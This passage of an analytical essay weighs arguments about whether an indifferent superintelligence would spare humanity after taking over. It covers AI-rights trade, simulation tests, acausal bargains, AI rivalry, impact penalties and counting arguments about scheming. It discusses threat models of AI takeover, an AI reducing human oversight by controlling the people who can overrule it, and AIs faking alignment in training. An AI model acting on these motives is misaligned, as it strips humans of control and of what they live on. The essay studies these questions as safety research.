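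Small contracts are different, because courts can enforce them. An AI might design a vaccine in return for some computing time. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side gains 3 units from each such trade, so after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. Peace is then the best choice for each side as long as it expects the other to keep the peace too.

That calculation treats distant earnings as equal to present ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just mean more rounds are needed, but this holds only for very patient players. If each round's earnings are worth 1 per cent less than those of the round before, even an endless series adds up to only 300 units. The total exceeds 5,000 only if the discount is below 0.06 per cent a round. That is about 20 per cent a year if a round takes a day, but if a round takes a year, the AI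 must be almost perfectly patient.

The proposal also depends on people having something to sell. AIs might buy land or computers from them, but Salib and Goldstein accept that this would give AIs a reason for peace only until the sales were complete. After that, human labour would have to stay valuable, which would depend on what the AI was short of.

In one thought experiment, an AI wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible and is better than people at everything, including looking after its own servers. If it is short of chips, it gains by hiring people to tend the servers, because people don't run on chips and it can pay them with things it has plenty of. If it is short of energy, people use up what it needs, so it has an incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

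Salib and Goldstein hope that a more capable AI would escape this shortage, for instance by building fusion reactors, and would then be short of chips instead. That might happen for a time. But making chips takes ordinary matter and energy, so an AI with an endless use for them would keep building more and would eventually run short of energy or materials again.

They acknowledge that rights make little difference to AIs that humans can easily control, and none to AIs so powerful that they would lose almost nothing by attacking and gain nothing from trade. "We are dead either way," they write of the second case. The proposal is meant for AIs between these extremes. Since wealth could help such an AI become much more powerful, they would attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on improving its own abilities without human oversight. The plan is therefore a way to keep premise 5 from coming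 true, and it offers little once an AI has the power to take what people live on.

### While machines still need people

AIs today depend on human industry for their chips, electricity and repairs, so an AI that lost its human workers would soon lose its computers too. *K* is therefore enormous. In the illustration, the work would be worth everything the AI hoped to achieve, rather than 3 units.

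*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how AI's need for human labour could end. People would help to build the first sophisticated general-purpose robots, perhaps with AIs designing the robots and managing the work. Today's robots are about as dextrous at general tasks as "an extremely drunk person", but they are improving quickly. Once robots could do almost all skilled physical work, they could mine materials, assemble more robots, and build new factories, power plants and chips without human help.

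While an AI still needs human workers, that need protects some people more than others. An AI that depended on chip engineers would also depend on the people who feed them, treat their illnesses and make their tools, and it might not know whom it could safely do without. That uncertainty, which Neyer stressed, would protect many people whose work has no obvious connection to computers, but it would do less for people who can't work at all.

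An AI that depends on human workers also has a motive to end that dependence. If it wants to be secure, building the machines that will replace them is one of the most valuable jobs those workers can do. An AI that seized power before the machines were ready would have good reason to keep its workforce fed and healthy, perhaps for years. Once the machines were ready, the same self-interest could lead it to use the farmland for something else.

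## Other practical reasons to keep humans or remove them

People could be useful to an indifferent AI even if they don't work for it. The AI might learn from them, find a use for them later, or meet someone willing to trade for them. But it might also do better without them, because they could switch it off or build a rival. *K* includes all these effects and is the net practical benefit to the AI of leaving humans the resources they live on. It is negative if the harms to the AI outweigh the benefits.

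Some of the longest lists of reasons to keep people appear in open letters written for future AIs to read. Alexey Turchin, who works on extending human life, began one with *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2017). His 2021 version contains about 40 arguments, including weak ones he kept on purpose, "hoping that at least one will work". *Epistle to the Successor* (Chakrabarti, 2025) revises a similar letter that James Miller and three co-authors wrote in 2023. An AI would know that the people who wrote these letters want to live, so it would have little reason to take their conclusions on trust.

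### Information and irreversible choices

Turchin argues that every person holds unique information that would be almost impossible to reconstruct. An AI might want to rerun human history to estimate what other civilisations and their AIs are like. Chakrabarti adds that humanity is a real example of an evolved intelligent species, which could be useful data if the AI ever met another one. Both also point out that killing everyone is irreversible, whereas an AI that spares people can change its mind later. An AI that expects to learn much more should therefore avoid the irreversible choice.

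Economists call the worth of being able to decide later option value. Suppose there is a probability *p* that people will one day be worth *W* to the AI, and that it could recreate them from records at a cost of *R*. By killing them now, the AI loses at most

*p* × (the smaller of *W* and *R*).

If the AI has good records, *R* may be small, which would make the loss small too. By Turchin's own figures, records could take far less material than living people. He estimates that keeping everyone alive in space habitats would take 10 tonnes of material per person, or about 100 billion tonnes in total. He also says that a few milligrams of advanced memory could hold exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). That is less than a gigabyte for each of 8 billion people, roughly enough for a genome but far too little for a brain. Even a million times as much memory would weigh only a few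 kilograms.

The value of information is therefore a better reason to scan people thoroughly than to leave them alive. Turchin seems to recognise this, because he asks any AI that must kill humanity to freeze or scan everyone's brain first. Chakrabarti replies that resurrecting people might take more resources than preserving them, and that resurrected people would trust the AI less. But their trust matters only if the AI needs something from them.

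The argument for sparing people because their loss would be irreversible is strongest while the AI can't yet scan them completely or doesn't know what is worth recording. Turchin also says that sparing humanity just means taking no action. That understates how much the AI would give up, because it would have to limit its industry to keep the Earth livable.

### Whether a curious AI would keep people

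When Elon Musk launched his AI company xAI in July 2023, he said he wanted its AI to be "maximally curious". He thought this would make it safe because "humanity is just much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). An AI that wanted only knowledge would still be indifferent to humans except as something to study.

The blogger Scott Alexander answered within days in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He wrote that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but the flies usually fare badly. A curious AI might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness, or make half of humanity miserable as a control group. It might dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles, then study simulations from then on. After learning what it wanted about people, it might find intelligent lizards more interesting, or take the Earth apart to build a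 particle accelerator. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It*, that happy, healthy, free people are not an especially efficient way to produce truths.

Musk's claim is most plausible for an AI that can't yet simulate a society accurately, because the easiest way to get accurate information about human society would then be to observe the real one. But even that AI wouldn't need 8 billion people, any more than a pollster needs to interview a whole country.

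Developers would also have to produce the right kind of curiosity. Alexander notes that an AI rewarded for seeming curious might learn to seek complexity by a formal measure, and by some such measures random noise is more complex than people. Yudkowsky and Soares cite xAI's chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after the company told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims that it could support. The incident shows that a model's behaviour is hard to control, but it is weak evidence about what a curious superintelligence would do.

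### Aliens who might pay

An AI that spread through space might meet aliens, or AIs that aliens had built. Chakrabarti suggests that these aliens or AIs could judge whether to trust it by how it had treated the people who made it. They might be able to tell whether humans had survived or been re-created later, because radio signals have been leaving the Earth for decades.

Soares accepts part of this in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. He thinks an AI might scan human brains and keep the scans in case it met aliens who would pay for them, and kind aliens might then give the scanned people somewhere to live. But once it had the scans, the AI could kill everyone and still sell the scans later. Aliens would protect living people only if they paid more for them than for scans, or if they punished AIs that had killed their makers.

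A commenter on Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research adds that the aliens' kindness would have to include regret at the loss of humans in particular, even if they could have a trillion other happy beings instead. But if there are many alien civilisations, only a few of them need to feel that way.

### Small chances of large rewards

Because sparing humans would cost an AI so little, even an unlikely reward could make it worthwhile. As an illustration with invented odds, suppose that an AI that spares people has a one-in-a-million chance of receiving 1 per cent of all reachable resources from a grateful stranger. The expected value of that chance, as a share of reachable resources, is

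10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸.

Christiano's highest figure for what an AI would gain by killing humans is 10⁻⁹ of its resources, so in this example the chance of a reward is worth ten times that gain.

The argument resembles Pascal's wager, which holds that even a small chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. It faces the same objection, that other imaginary strangers might reward the opposite act. Soares asks why someone running a simulation would not reward an AI for being very good at pursuing its own goals. If that reward is equally large and equally likely, killing people also brings an expected reward of 10⁻⁸. The two rewards cancel out, leaving the original 10⁻⁹ in favour of taking what people live on.

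Now let *p* be the chance of a reward for sparing people, *q* the chance of an equal reward for killing them, *R* this time the size of the reward, and *c* the cost of sparing them. The AI should spare them when

(*p* − *q*) × *R* > *c*.

With the numbers above, *p* has to exceed *q* by more than one in ten million. If *p* is one in a million, *q* can be almost nine-tenths as large and people still survive. The objection therefore succeeds only if the rewards cancel almost exactly, and a modest reason to expect *p* to be larger than *q* would defeat it.

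Greenblatt offers one possible reason. He finds it unclear why any distant party would want a powerless group of humans dead, except that somebody might have people harmed to threaten those who care about them. Turchin offers another, which is that killing people is irreversible. An AI that spares people can usually still kill them later for a reward, but killing them may permanently rule out any reward for sparing them.

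Soares mainly doubts that *p* is large enough to matter. He writes that distant strangers could care about countless things, and asks, "Why us, rather than giant gold obelisks?" If *p* were below one in ten million, the reward in the example wouldn't make up for the resources needed to spare people, even if nobody rewarded killing them.

An AI might also ignore all tiny chances of huge rewards, because otherwise anyone could manipulate it by making up a story about such a reward. Turchin recognises this problem and replies that some of the relevant chances may not be tiny, especially the chance that the AI is living in a simulation.

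### The chance of being in a test

In 2007 Rolf Nelson proposed a way to make a dangerous AI doubt that its world was real. As Turchin recounts it, Nelson promised that if humanity ever built a friendly superintelligence, it would simulate AIs that had escaped human control and switch off any that destroyed the simulated humanity. A real escaped AI couldn't rule out being in one of these simulations, so it would have a reason to leave people alone.

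Soares objects to schemes that try to control an AI by promising to hurt it. He considers these schemes threats, and he expects a capable agent to ignore threats as a policy, because an agent that gives in to them will receive more.

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes rewarding AIs that spare humans. If humanity builds a friendly superintelligence and settles much of the universe, it should simulate many societies on the verge of building advanced AI and test any AI that takes over one of them. To pass, the AI must leave people free on Earth and alter its own code so that it will never harm them, and it must do both before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is real. An AI that passes gets 10 real planets to use as it likes, while one that fails gets at most a server to run on.

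Let *s* be the probability that the AI assigns to being in one of these simulations. By sparing people it gives up one planet if its world is real and gains 10 if it isn't, so it should spare them when

10 × *s* > 1 × (1 − *s*),

which means when *s* is greater than 1/11, or about 9 per cent. A larger reward would lower the threshold.

Matolcsi counts the AI's loss from sparing humans as one planet, however, which leaves out the delay. An AI that wanted the whole reachable universe would lose about a quarter of a galaxy by waiting a month to keep the Earth livable, far more than the 10 planets the simulators would offer. To keep the ten-to-one ratio, they would have to offer about two and a half galaxies. They could do this if they had billions of galaxies, but they would have to give that much to every AI that passed, which limits how many they could test.

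Soares also thinks the AI could recognise the real world, because reality contains vastly more computing power than any simulation humans could build. The AI could, for example, attempt a calculation that no such simulation could complete. Matolcsi agrees that this would expose simulations run with today's technology, but his simulators would have the resources of a civilisation that spanned galaxies, and could even use real planets if computers weren't enough. The AI would also have to commit itself before it had checked whether its world was real.

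The plan therefore works only on an AI that is strong enough to take over the world and able to bind its future versions, but still unsure whether the world is real. An AI might not know how to make such a commitment permanent until it was also clever enough to check whether the world is real.

### Trade between parties who never meet

Acausal trade is cooperation between parties who have no contact and can only predict each other. For example, two copies of the same program might be in separate rooms, each choosing whether to keep £1 or have £3 delivered to the other room. Neither can influence the other, but they will make the same choice because they are identical. Each ends up with £3 if both give, but only £1 if both keep. Under some theories of rational choice, each copy should therefore give.

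Matolcsi sees his plan as a trade of this kind. Humans who succeed in one possible history reward AIs in their own world, and in return AIs that take over in other histories spare the humans there. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, all these histories really happen, as separate branches of the universe.

Soares helped develop a theory that recommends giving in the two-room case, but he denies that it would make an AI generous. An agent that follows the theory cooperates only when the other side's behaviour depends on the agent's. If the other room held a rock with "cooperate" written on it that always delivered £3, the agent would keep its £1 and end up with £4.

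Soares compares people who launch an AI they don't understand to the rock, because they can't tell an AI that would repay them from one that would betray them, and would release either. The AI is already free when it decides whether to repay them, and it gets more by betraying them. People who understood AI minds well enough to tell the difference could probably build a friendly AI, and so would not need the bargain.

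This is a strong argument against expecting gratitude from an AI that has already won. It applies less directly to successful humans in another branch, who still have something to offer. Matolcsi quotes Soares's three objections to trading with them: successful branches might be extremely rare, the humans in them wouldn't know what the AIs elsewhere wanted, and those humans might prefer to spend their resources on something else.

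To illustrate the first objection, Soares supposes that humanity would have needed to win 75 coin tosses in a row to succeed, so only about one branch in 4 × 10²² would do so. That figure is within Ord's range for the number of reachable stars, so the successful humans could barely obtain one star in trade even if they gave up everything they had. But sparing the Earth may take only a billionth of an AI's resources. In that case, if successful humans offered 1 per cent of theirs, the trade could work as long as success required winning no more than about 23 coin tosses.

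Matolcsi doubts that the outcome is as settled as Soares suggests. He also thinks the count could start 200 years ago, when many more futures were open. His plan avoids the second objection because an AI that receives 10 planets can decide for itself what to do with them. He answers the third objection by saying some people would give from their own share, and he promises to do so himself if he lives to have one.

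Much of Soares's essay is about whether an AI would hand over half the universe, which is a much larger request than sparing the Earth. He grants that a star is easier to get than a galaxy, and an asteroid easier than a star, but he still guesses that humanity would get nothing. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, he says he isn't arguing with high confidence that humanity won't end up on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo, though most such outcomes begin with something he would call death.

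In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt finds the replies he has heard to such arguments unconvincing. He accepts that nearly everyone in a position to help might have better uses for their resources. But because sparing humans would take so few resources, he thinks it could be enough if a tiny fraction of them used a modest share of what they had. He concedes that the AI would have to care about at least one of these forms of trade, and that this "isn't obvious". An AI that rejected all such reasoning would never observe any loss from doing so.

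### Whether people would be a threat

One practical reason to remove people is to stop them from building a rival AI. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that a humanity that has just built one superintelligence could build another, which could threaten the first even if people alone could not. He expects killing everyone would be easier than monitoring them well enough to stop every attempt, especially since clever people would try to evade the monitoring.

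Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written widely on advanced AI, replied that an AI could police people by assigning each person several superintelligent guards, who could also look after the people and run their equipment. He thinks this would need few resources compared with keeping the people alive, and far less than a trillionth of the AI's total. Christiano similarly thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the risk of serious trouble from humans to well under one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

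Guarding people would take a much larger share of an AI's resources soon after a takeover than later on. If the guards for each person needed a kilowatt of computing power, about what one of today's AI chips uses, guards for 8 billion people would need 8 trillion watts. That is about twice as much electricity as the world now generates, so it would be a very large burden for an AI that had just taken over. For an AI with a complete Dyson swarm, it would be about two parts in 100 trillion of the Sun's output, which supports Shulman's figure.

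An AI could also prevent people from building a rival superintelligence without killing everyone or guarding each person. For example, it could destroy the factories that make advanced chips and watch for any attempt to rebuild them, which would take far fewer guards. People would then be disempowered and much poorer, but most might survive.

Turchin adds that attempts at mass killing would stiffen resistance and make people more likely to switch the AI off. He also argues that killing everyone would never make sense for an AI. While it depended on human power stations, killing everyone would destroy the AI too. By the time it could survive without people, their weapons might no longer be able to harm it. But an AI that could survive a nuclear attack might still lose to another superintelligence, which is the danger Soares has in mind.

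### The value of removing a veto

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, treats human control as a cost to almost any goal. Suppose there is a probability *h* that people will override an AI, and that it expects to lose *L* of its goal if they do. Its expected loss is

*h* × *L*.

Whenever both numbers are above zero, the AI would do better with a lower *h*, whatever its goal is. Clark derives this without assuming anything about how goals are distributed, so Gallow's results on random desires don't refute it.

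But the argument doesn't show how strong the incentive is or how the AI would respond to it. Clark concedes that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction". The AI could reduce *h* by killing people, but also by obeying them, making itself indispensable or influencing their decisions, and it would choose whichever gave the best result once drawbacks were counted.

Clark's argument also applies to an AI that cares about people. An AI whose goal was the total welfare of 8 billion people wouldn't kill them, but it could gain control of the few who were able to overrule it. If there were 1,000 of them and everyone was equally well off, even ruining their lives completely would reduce total welfare by only about one part in 8 million. Humans could therefore lose control to a well-meaning AI and still keep the resources they live on.

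The argument assumes that the AI is sure of its goal and of its own competence. An AI that thought it might be wrong about either could value human correction, and *L* might then be zero or negative. The argument also excludes agents that, for some pairs of outcomes, neither prefer one nor rank the two as equal. Some researchers have proposed building such agents so that they accept being shut down.

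Once an AI has taken over, *h* is close to zero, so the AI has little to gain by removing the veto. This motive is therefore strongest in an AI that can't yet be sure of winning. The motive to take resources instead grows with the AI's power, because a more powerful AI can take them more easily.

### Races and wars between AIs

In the discussion of Soares's post, Christiano expects conflict between powerful AIs to be the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. He then lists weak AIs that kill people in order to win, perhaps by carrying out threats, and AIs with other motives, such as impatience or dislike of humans. He ranks all of these above an AI that kills people incidentally for resources because it doesn't care about them at all. He ranks that case lower because he thinks few AIs would be so indifferent, which doesn't imply that an indifferent AI would spare people.

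An AI can lose more by waiting if it has a rival. If one AI controls everything, waiting a month loses it about one part in 60 billion of what it could reach, but an AI competing with another can lose resources to its rival while it waits.

Suppose two equal rivals each double their industry every seven months, roughly the rate implied by Armstrong and Sandberg's plan. If one falls a month behind to keep the Earth livable, it will have about 9 per cent less industry than the other. If they then divide the reachable universe in proportion to their industry, its share falls from 50 per cent to about 47.5 per cent. As a share of the total, that loss is about 1.5 billion times what a single AI with no rivals would lose from the same delay. If they instead fight a war in which the stronger side takes everything, the delayed rival could end up with nothing.

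An AI in an industrial race with other AIs might take farmland and fuel from people even if it would rather leave them alone. Greenblatt lists such a race, among AIs that can't coordinate, as one case where a small motive to keep people alive would not be enough. He adds that when many AIs are out of human control, one of them is more likely to benefit from mass deaths, for instance from a pandemic. But an AI that still needed human allies might have a reason to kill fewer people.

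The rivals could avoid most of this loss by agreeing to leave the Earth alone. If both waited a month, neither would fall behind, and together they would lose only the original one part in 60 billion. But each would gain by breaking the agreement while the other kept it, so the agreement would hold only if they could check on each other or commit in advance. Turchin proposes that they merge into a single AI, which would pursue each rival's goals in proportion to the resources that rival contributed.

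Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. In that case, war would endanger people for less time, and the winner would have no rivals left to make it hurry.

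## Whether human survival is a default that needs no reason

Turchin, Salib and others who argue that an AI would spare people try to give it a motive for doing so. Some critics think an AI would need a motive to remove people, not to spare them. They argue that people already exist and feed themselves, and will continue to do so unless something removes them. Removing 8 billion people would be an enormous act, and anyone who predicts an act should be able to name the motive. If a man tells the police that his neighbour is going to burn his house down, they ask why she would do it rather than why she would leave it standing.

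Soares wrote *But why would the AI kill us?* largely to answer this objection. His imaginary questioner suggests that an AI might let us live because killing us would take effort that it had no motive to make.

### Pinker's question

In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, an essay for the website Edge, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker (2015) considered whether an AI would deliberately disable its safeguards and asked, "Why would it want to?" He wrote that intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and that the goal itself comes from somewhere else. In his view, despots want to rule because of how natural selection shaped the human brain, and people who expect clever machines to depose their masters are projecting human psychology onto the machines.

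The evolutionary biologist Mark Pagel (2015) wrote in *Machines That Can Think Will Do More Good Than Harm* that thinking machines are "neither for us nor against us". He argued that self-interest belongs to things that want to stay alive and reproduce, and that a computer doesn't mind being switched off. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador later made a similar case in *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, in Scientific American. They argued that AI never had to evolve, so it has no survival instinct and no resulting impulse to dominate. LeCun opened an online discussion, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, with their line that intelligence does not create a drive for domination "any more than horns do".

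Pinker argues that intelligence is separate from goals, which is the orthogonality thesis that Bostrom and Yudkowsky also accept. He infers that a clever machine need not be hostile, and they infer that it need not be kind. Both inferences are sound. Pagel's phrase fairly describes an indifferent AI, so both sides agree that the AI need not hold a grudge against anyone. They disagree about whether an AI without a grudge would leave things as they are.

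Pinker does discuss the worry that an AI might be so good at one of its goals, such as commandeering energy, that it would trample on others, such as human safety. He replies that engineers will build in safeguards, as they do for table saws, and that slow progress will give them plenty of time. The point about time is now weaker, because Pinker thought human-level AI was still 15 to 25 years away, "just as it always has been", and AI has advanced much faster than he expected. Engineers may still build good safeguards, which is a reason to doubt that an indifferent AI will ever take over, but we can't infer from this what such an AI would do if it did.

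Pagel concedes that if machines had to compete for electricity or fuel to survive, and could change their own behaviour, they might become self-interested and eventually do terrible things to people. He adds that we would have to set this in motion ourselves. On Omohundro's account, people do that whenever they give a capable enough machine a goal that takes energy. The chess robot seeks a power supply because it can't play chess without one, even if it has no fear of death.

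### What staying alive requires

People need sunlight on their fields, breathable air and tolerable temperatures every day. An AI could kill them by taking those resources for other uses, without attacking them, just as a farmer who diverts a stream to water his crops dries up the pond it feeds. The objection overlooks this when it assumes that people will survive unless someone acts against them. To leave people alone, an AI would have to go without those resources for as long as they lived.

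Our long record of survival also offers little reassurance, because for all of human history nobody was able to block out the Sun or boil the oceans. The record is evidence only that people survive when nothing else can take what they live on, and the AI assumed in premise 5 could take it.

The objection also assumes that an act that killed everyone would be aimed at them. The Xerces blue butterfly lived on the sand dunes of San Francisco and died out in the 1940s, after the city had built over most of the dunes. The builders wanted houses and weren't trying to kill the butterfly. Christiano's main worry about habitat, the by-products of rapid industrialisation, is similar. An AI could make thousands of decisions about reactors and cooling systems without deciding anything about people. People would be safe by default only if the AI had no motive for any project large enough to disturb the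 planet, which is a much stronger assumption than that it has no wish to kill.

The default could even change from survival to death. Once a Dyson swarm of solar collectors surrounded the Sun, people would have daylight only if the collectors kept moving out of the way. People would then die unless the AI acted to keep them alive.

### Who has to prove what

The critics are right that a prediction needs a motive. Under premises 2 and 3 the AI has one, because more resources serve its goals and taking the ones humans use yields a net gain. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, who name Pinker and Pagel among the people they disagree with, ask them, as they ask Tipler, for an argument that taking what humans live on would not yield a net gain.

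This meets the critics' demand only if the premises are true. Pinker, discussing a human villain with an army of robots, warned that a disaster is easy to imagine but depends on a chain of probabilities that have to be multiplied. Likewise, if someone gives each of the five premises here an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is about 33 per cent. A critic can fairly ask for evidence for each premise. But pointing out that people are already here doesn't refute the argument, because none of the premises denies that.

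### The gap and the billionaire

Yudkowsky's 2024 argument about sunlight was a reply to people who want AI to develop as fast as possible, some of whom say the solar system is so big that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone. He accepts that leaving a gap in the swarm of solar collectors to let sunlight reach the Earth would take less than a billionth of the AI's energy, but says the AI would still be slightly better off without the gap. He argues that it would have no reason to leave one unless it cared about something on Earth that needs sunlight.

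A swarm of solar collectors surrounding the Sun would need a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth, and about 2.2 billion gaps of that size would make up the entire sphere. If an AI cares about nothing that lies behind any of them, and has no practical use for what is there, it has no reason to leave one open rather than another. If the smallness of the loss were reason enough to leave one gap open, the same reason would apply to every gap, and the AI would not build the swarm at all.

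His comparison with Bernard Arnault works the same way. Arnault has $170 billion and could easily spend $77 on a cookie, but his wealth is almost no evidence of whether he wants to. If he spent his money at random, $77 at a time, he would run out after about 2.2 billion purchases. He could spend $77 on far more than 2.2 billion different things, so he would probably never get to any particular one.

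Several readers objected that Arnault is more generous than Yudkowsky's comparison suggests. He has given roughly $100 million to charity, so it would have been correct to guess that he would spare a little for the less fortunate. Another reader thought he would probably pay $77 to save a harmless alien species from extinction. Both points are reasonable, but they are about what Arnault values, and the comparison is about an agent that doesn't value what it is being asked to spare. Whether an AI would place some value on the people who built it is a separate question.

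Another weakness of the comparison bears more directly on the default. Arnault would be giving away his own money, but the daylight already falls on us, so the AI would have to take it. A closer comparison is whether Arnault would take $77 from you. He almost certainly wouldn't, but the law, his reputation and his conscience restrain him, and an indifferent AI that had taken over would face few or no such restraints.

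An agent that judges its choices only by their results also has no reason to distinguish between giving up $77 and declining to take it, because either way it ends up with $77 less than it could have had. Most people feel a difference between the two. An AI could treat them differently too, but its makers would have to design or train it to do so.

### Machines that treat inaction as normal

The objection succeeds for some kinds of AI. An AI that does very little, or whose goal is small and soon finished, like Gallow's milk-fetching Sia, may have no use for people's farmland. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept this, and their conclusion is about powerful, autonomous agents that maximise some score. They recommend research on "domestic" AIs, which would pursue their goals in a more limited way.

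Another approach is to make an AI count its own interference as a cost. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied how to do this at the AI company DeepMind. They begin with two examples. A robot has to cross a room quickly, and there is a vase on the shortest path. Its designers want it to walk around the vase. Another robot has to make an omelette, and its designers want it to break the eggs. Nobody can list everything a robot should leave alone, so Krakovna and colleagues subtract a general penalty for changing the world. At each step the agent receives

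task reward − β × *d*(actual state, baseline state).

Here *d* measures how far the actual state of the world has moved from a baseline, and β sets how heavily that distance is penalized. With a suitable β, the penalty is larger than the value of the few seconds the first robot would save by smashing the vase, but smaller than the value of the omelette.

To choose a baseline, the designers have to define the default exactly, and the obvious choices cause problems. One such choice is the state of the world when the agent started. In a simulated sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Eating the dish is irreversible, so an agent with this baseline takes it off the belt to stop the customer from eating it. A powerful AI with this baseline might try to stop people from making any permanent change to the world.

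Another possible baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never done anything. Suppose the agent gets a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before the vase falls and breaks. It collects the reward and then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. By the same logic, an AI doctor that had earned its reward for curing a patient would then have a reason to let the patient die.

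Krakovna and colleagues prefer to compare the world with how it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is then penalized once for each change and gains nothing by undoing a rescue. To catch delayed harm, such as putting a vase on a conveyor belt that will break it two steps later, the method also compares how each case would unfold if the agent took no further action.

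The designers must also choose how to measure change. A simple measure asks only whether the agent could still return to the baseline. But then one broken vase incurs the same penalty as a hundred, because neither can be undone. Krakovna and colleagues instead look at every possible state *x* and ask how much harder it has become to reach:

*d* = average over *x* of max(*R*(baseline, *x*) − *R*(actual, *x*), 0).

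In the simplest version, *R* is 1 if the agent can get from the first state to the second and 0 if it can't. The measure is therefore the share of all states that the agent has put out of reach.

In simple simulated worlds, this measure avoided all the failures above when Krakovna and colleagues combined it with the step-by-step baseline. So did attainable utility, a measure from later work by Turner and colleagues of how well the agent could pursue each of a range of goals. The version that Krakovna and colleagues tested penalises both increases and decreases in this ability. Seizing a power station would make many goals easier to achieve, so the penalty would apply to the kind of resource-seeking that instrumental convergence predicts.

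An AI with such a penalty could satisfy premise 1, placing no final value on humans, and still leave them alone. It would take what they live on only when

*V* − *C* > *K* + *F* + β × *d*.

This protection is limited, however, because *d* is never more than 1, so an AI that could gain more than β by darkening the Earth would still do it. Designers could set β very high, but then the AI might refuse to do ordinary work. Suppose the world consists of a hundred vases that can be broken but not repaired. Breaking one puts half of all possible combinations out of reach, so *d* is already 1/2. Breaking all hundred raises it only to just under 1. A penalty large enough to prevent the worst disaster would therefore also stop the AI from even breaking an egg. Designers could give some states more weight than others, but they would then have to decide which states matter, which a general penalty was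 supposed to avoid.

Doing nothing can also cause harm. If an AI runs a city's power supply, doing nothing might cause a blackout, and the penalty would treat the blackout as normal. The step-by-step baseline also gives an AI no reason to repair damage it did earlier. Krakovna and colleagues call avoiding the failures they describe "a bare minimum" for an agent that is both safe and useful, and they don't present their method as a complete solution.

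Human survival would be a default for an AI of this kind, because engineers would have made it one. Not every powerful AI will necessarily be designed this way, since companies also want systems that get a great deal done.

### From no reason to a low probability

Both sides have a burden of proof. If critics can't assume that people will survive merely because nobody has proved otherwise, their opponents can't assume that an AI won't care about people merely because nobody has given a reason why it should. The lack of a reason to expect an AI to care doesn't make it unlikely to care.

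Scott Alexander criticises the optimists' version of the mistake in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The economist Tyler Cowen had written that nobody could foresee the effects of AI, just as nobody had foreseen those of the printing press, and that society should go ahead with AI anyway. Alexander summarises this argument as the claim that we have no idea what will happen, so it will be fine. He replies that if a 100-mile-long alien starship were approaching the Earth, having no idea what the aliens wanted would not be a reason to relax.

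Past cases don't settle whether human survival is the default, because the answer depends on which cases you choose. Alexander notes that humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions since it began farming, which suggests a risk near zero. He then counts about a dozen times when a more intelligent species succeeded its ancestor, and says that the ancestor was wiped out each time, which suggests a risk near 100 per cent. The second list is questionable, since an ancestral species can disappear by gradually turning into its successor. But the first list is no better as a guide to something that has never happened before.

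You also can't list a hundred things the aliens might do, only one of which is killing everybody, and put the danger at 1 per cent, because the items need not be equally likely. Pessimists about AI have to avoid the same mistake, because one of their main arguments also depends on counting possibilities.

### Counting goals and arrangements

*counting arguments in ai safety* (2026) sets out and criticises the counting argument for premise 1. According to this argument, a superintelligence could have an enormous range of goals, but only a tiny fraction of them are compatible with human survival. Unless we have good reason to think that training strongly selects for that fraction, the AI's goals will probably fall outside it.

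A related version of the argument is that hardly any of the possible arrangements of the solar system's atoms include a living person, so an AI looking for the arrangement that best serves some unrelated goal is unlikely to choose one with people in it. This shows what follows if an AI is indifferent to people, but it doesn't show that an AI will be indifferent. Hardly any arrangements include a bicycle either, yet many bicycles exist because people want and make them.

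Counting also requires a rule about what to count. The essay illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which involves a triangle with three equal sides drawn inside a circle so that its corners touch the edge. The probability that a random straight line across the circle is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how you choose the line. It is 1/3 if you join two random points on the edge, 1/2 if you choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if you choose the line's midpoint at random from the whole area of the circle. In the same way, the share of goals that favour humans depends on whether you count descriptions of goals, settings of a neural network, or patterns of behaviour.

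### A parody about addition

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object that counting arguments would have led to a badly wrong prediction about existing AI systems. Their *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) mainly discusses scheming, in which an AI pretends during training to share its makers' aims so that it can pursue others later. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had argued that many different goals could lead an AI to scheme, whereas an AI that did well in training without scheming would need a fairly specific goal. He inferred that, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

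They reply with a parody. Researchers trained a neural network to add four-digit numbers by showing it 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers, and a vast number of rules fit those examples but get nearly all the other sums wrong. Among all the rules that fit the examples, the share that get even half of the remaining sums right is too small for standard mathematical software to calculate. Counting therefore predicts that the network will memorise the examples and fail at everything else, but real networks learn to add.

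Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that the bad networks exist by deliberately training some that were almost perfect on their training examples but got under 53 per cent of new ones right, where guessing would get 50. Ordinary training on the same task produced a network that got 98.5 per cent of new examples right. So training doesn't pick at random from all the networks that fit the examples.

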